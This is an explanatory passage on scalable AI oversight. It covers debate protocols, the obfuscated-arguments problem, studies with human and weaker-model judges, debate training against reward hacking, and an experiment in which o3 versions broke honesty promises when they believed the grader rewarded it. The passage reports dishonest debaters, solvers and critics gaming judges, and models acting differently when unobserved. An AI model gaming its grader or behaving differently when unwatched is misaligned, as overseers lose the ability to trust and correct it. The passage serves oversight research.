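Suppose one system says that 1,048,576 invoices add up to £50 million, and its opponent disagrees. The first system splits the invoices in half and gives a subtotal for each half. The opponent picks the half whose subtotal it disputes, and the first system splits that half again. After 20 rounds a single invoice is left, and the judge reads it. The judge also checks in each round that the two subtotals add up to the figure that was split, but doesn't have to add up all the invoices.

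Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with only polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP and probably much more. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

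*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater. In its model, the work takes T steps, some of which depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract means what the client wants. Debater A writes out every step. Debater B either accepts the work or names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

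They prove that the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs only about T log T steps of computation. The number of human judgements does not depend on T, so people would judge the same number of passages in a 1,000-page contract as in a ten-page one.

People disagree, so a second theorem treats each human judgement as a probability. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and A leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. A must state how likely people are to agree, say 75%. If B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A wins only if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The judge accepts a correct final answer with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer.

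The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to human opinion. If K is 2, changing the chance of a "yes" on every question by one percentage point changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than two points. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because A loses if its figure is wrong by a sixth of a percentage point. Researchers seldom try to keep such numbers small in proofs of this kind, but the number is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the work.

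Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean. The theorem requires that the debaters predict human judgements accurately and that people could have checked the work in full with enough time. The proof does not establish that real debates meet these conditions. The specification is human judgement, so the procedure gives the wrong verdict if people would misjudge the disputed step.

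Later work changes different parts of this model. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to inspect, and finds that even complex tasks can need very few. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person making mistakes when carrying out a check. Its guarantees therefore depend on how often the check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly, and somebody has to supply both error rates for each use.

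Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two debaters may not be equally able and that both may be untruthful. They offer methods that need only one AI system. These work if the final answer would stay the same even if a small share ε of the human judgements were wrong. In one version, the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so an answer that can tolerate errors in 1% of them needs some multiple of 100 judgements. The methods might work for a review that averages many studies, but they would not work for a contract that one bad clause can ruin, because the checker might have to look at every clause. Debate can handle such a contract if the opposing debater finds the bad clause.

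### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where. A dishonest debater divides a false claim into parts, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can work out which.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 400-digit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two 200-digit primes. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and its square root, then splits that range into ten parts and claims that none contains a divisor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor. The honest debater therefore has to guess which part to dispute, with one chance in ten of being right, and the dishonest debater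 splits that part into ten again. After about 200 rounds, only one number is left. It is almost certainly not a divisor, in which case the honest debater loses.

Leike replies that people can learn how the quick test works and accept its result as evidence. He concedes that an AI system might have a reliable intuition that it cannot support with any evidence. In that case an assistant could point out the lack of evidence, and people would throw the work away, whether the system was reporting its intuition honestly or hiding a deception. They would lose some good work this way, but Leike thinks the loss would be acceptable in alignment research.

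Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of saying which one is false. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities. In the example, the estimator could put each of the ten parts at 90%. If the prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, it cannot show that any particular figure is wrong.

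The prover therefore gains nothing from a flaw that it cannot find. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives conditions from complexity theory under which such debates remain sound. Broadly, small errors in the estimator's probabilities must not add up to a different final answer. Long arguments that depend on every step may not meet that condition.

### Studies with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people recruited online. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement, then either read a debate or questioned a single AI "consultant", and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The consultant was the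 same model and argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it, true or false.

The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken belief about the subject. They also ran the experiment with AI models as judges. The table shows the models' results from runs with no beliefs added to their instructions.

| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
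|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, so replacing their first answers with coin tosses would also have improved their score, to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues get a firmer result by adding the people who read a debate before joining a group discussion. Of this combined group, 61.3% answered correctly after reading, which is unlikely to be luck.

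People's confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, 75% were right, though only about a quarter of the group was that confident. Discussing it with other people did not help, as 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Overseers usually deal with a system that is right most of the time, so a new method has to do better than simply trusting it. That is harder than beating a consultant who is wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran this harder test in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Everyone could talk freely with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The model was wrong on only a quarter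 of the questions, so an improvement of eight points on those would add two points to the total.

In the second study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and one group also got the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Such research can leave an overseer worse off, because someone who is more confident in a wrong answer has less reason to keep checking it.

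In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which tests oversight on a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts use the model to answer hard questions, and their answers are checked against experts' answers. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues got a more hopeful result than those above, finding that people talking with a model did better than either the people or the model alone.

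Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. The reanalysis suggests that part of the gain may have come simply from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions. This strategy would score 80% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) without the person judging any arguments. The strategy has no advantage over the model alone if the person knows nothing that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

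### Weaker models judging stronger ones

In debate experiments, researchers often use a weak AI model in place of the human judge because it can judge thousands of cases cheaply. In many of the early experiments where debate succeeded, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped these judges mainly by giving them evidence, and results were mixed when judges could already see everything.

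Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed. The researchers compared this with the solver arguing alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, which software could mark. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when giving it with how many of the cases that deserve it the judge catches.

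| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
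| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

When the critic helped, it was mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. For the critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the criticism. In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique, treating the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise.

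Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but it fits the idea that a critique works as a witness. A programming critic can give an input on which the program fails, but the judge uses that witness only by working through the input, rather than just noting that the critic objected.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

Most of these experiments used models that had already been trained. Oversight during training is harder because the judge's verdict then serves, like a fitness function, as the score that the model is trained to raise.

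Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model (the solver) on competition-style maths problems using verdicts from a weaker model (the judge). The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. In the main comparison, the researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy. With no critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

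They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. Keeping accuracy steady matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

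The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it also prevented longer explanations that might have helped an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues think a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge without such limits. They discuss a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to win with false criticisms. The model in that experiment had largely mastered the easier problems before training began, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

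### Models that learn to please the grader

NASA's antenna search could exploit errors in the simulator, but it never received the measurements that engineers later used to check the result, and the antenna itself was a bent wire with no knowledge of the engineers. A language model, however, is trained on a great deal of text about how people test and grade AI systems, and training may teach it to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions, so people cannot tell the two apart by checking their work.

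In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

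| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version could be very honest, but whether it was depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and the leaders instead, so the later models were not simply more easily swayed by documents. The method also correctly identified whom test models aimed to please when the researchers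 had deliberately trained them to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, so the figures do not show how a released model would behave. Some feature of the documents may also have made the grader's preferences more persuasive. But the experiment is good evidence that training for capability can make a model more responsive to its grader without anyone intending it.

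Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with further training, because working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well in many different tasks. If so, spreading a fixed amount of training over more varied tasks should favour this strategy over tricks that work on only one. For example, if developers use 10,000 training attempts on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If they divide the attempts evenly among 1,000 tasks, the trick can be rewarded at most ten times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded on every attempt.

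Doing each task as intended is also a general strategy, so more varied training does not favour pleasing the grader when both strategies earn the same reward. Pleasing the grader gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes. More varied training therefore makes it more important to have graders that are hard to fool, which critique and debate are meant to provide.

Even a very good grader can judge only the work it sees. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that follows its grader may behave unpredictably when it thinks there is no grader. Leike proposes continuing to evaluate AI systems after release, so that any piece of work has some chance of being inspected. If a model can tell which work people will inspect, it can behave differently on the rest, as Charles Ofria's digital organisms did when they recognised his test environment.
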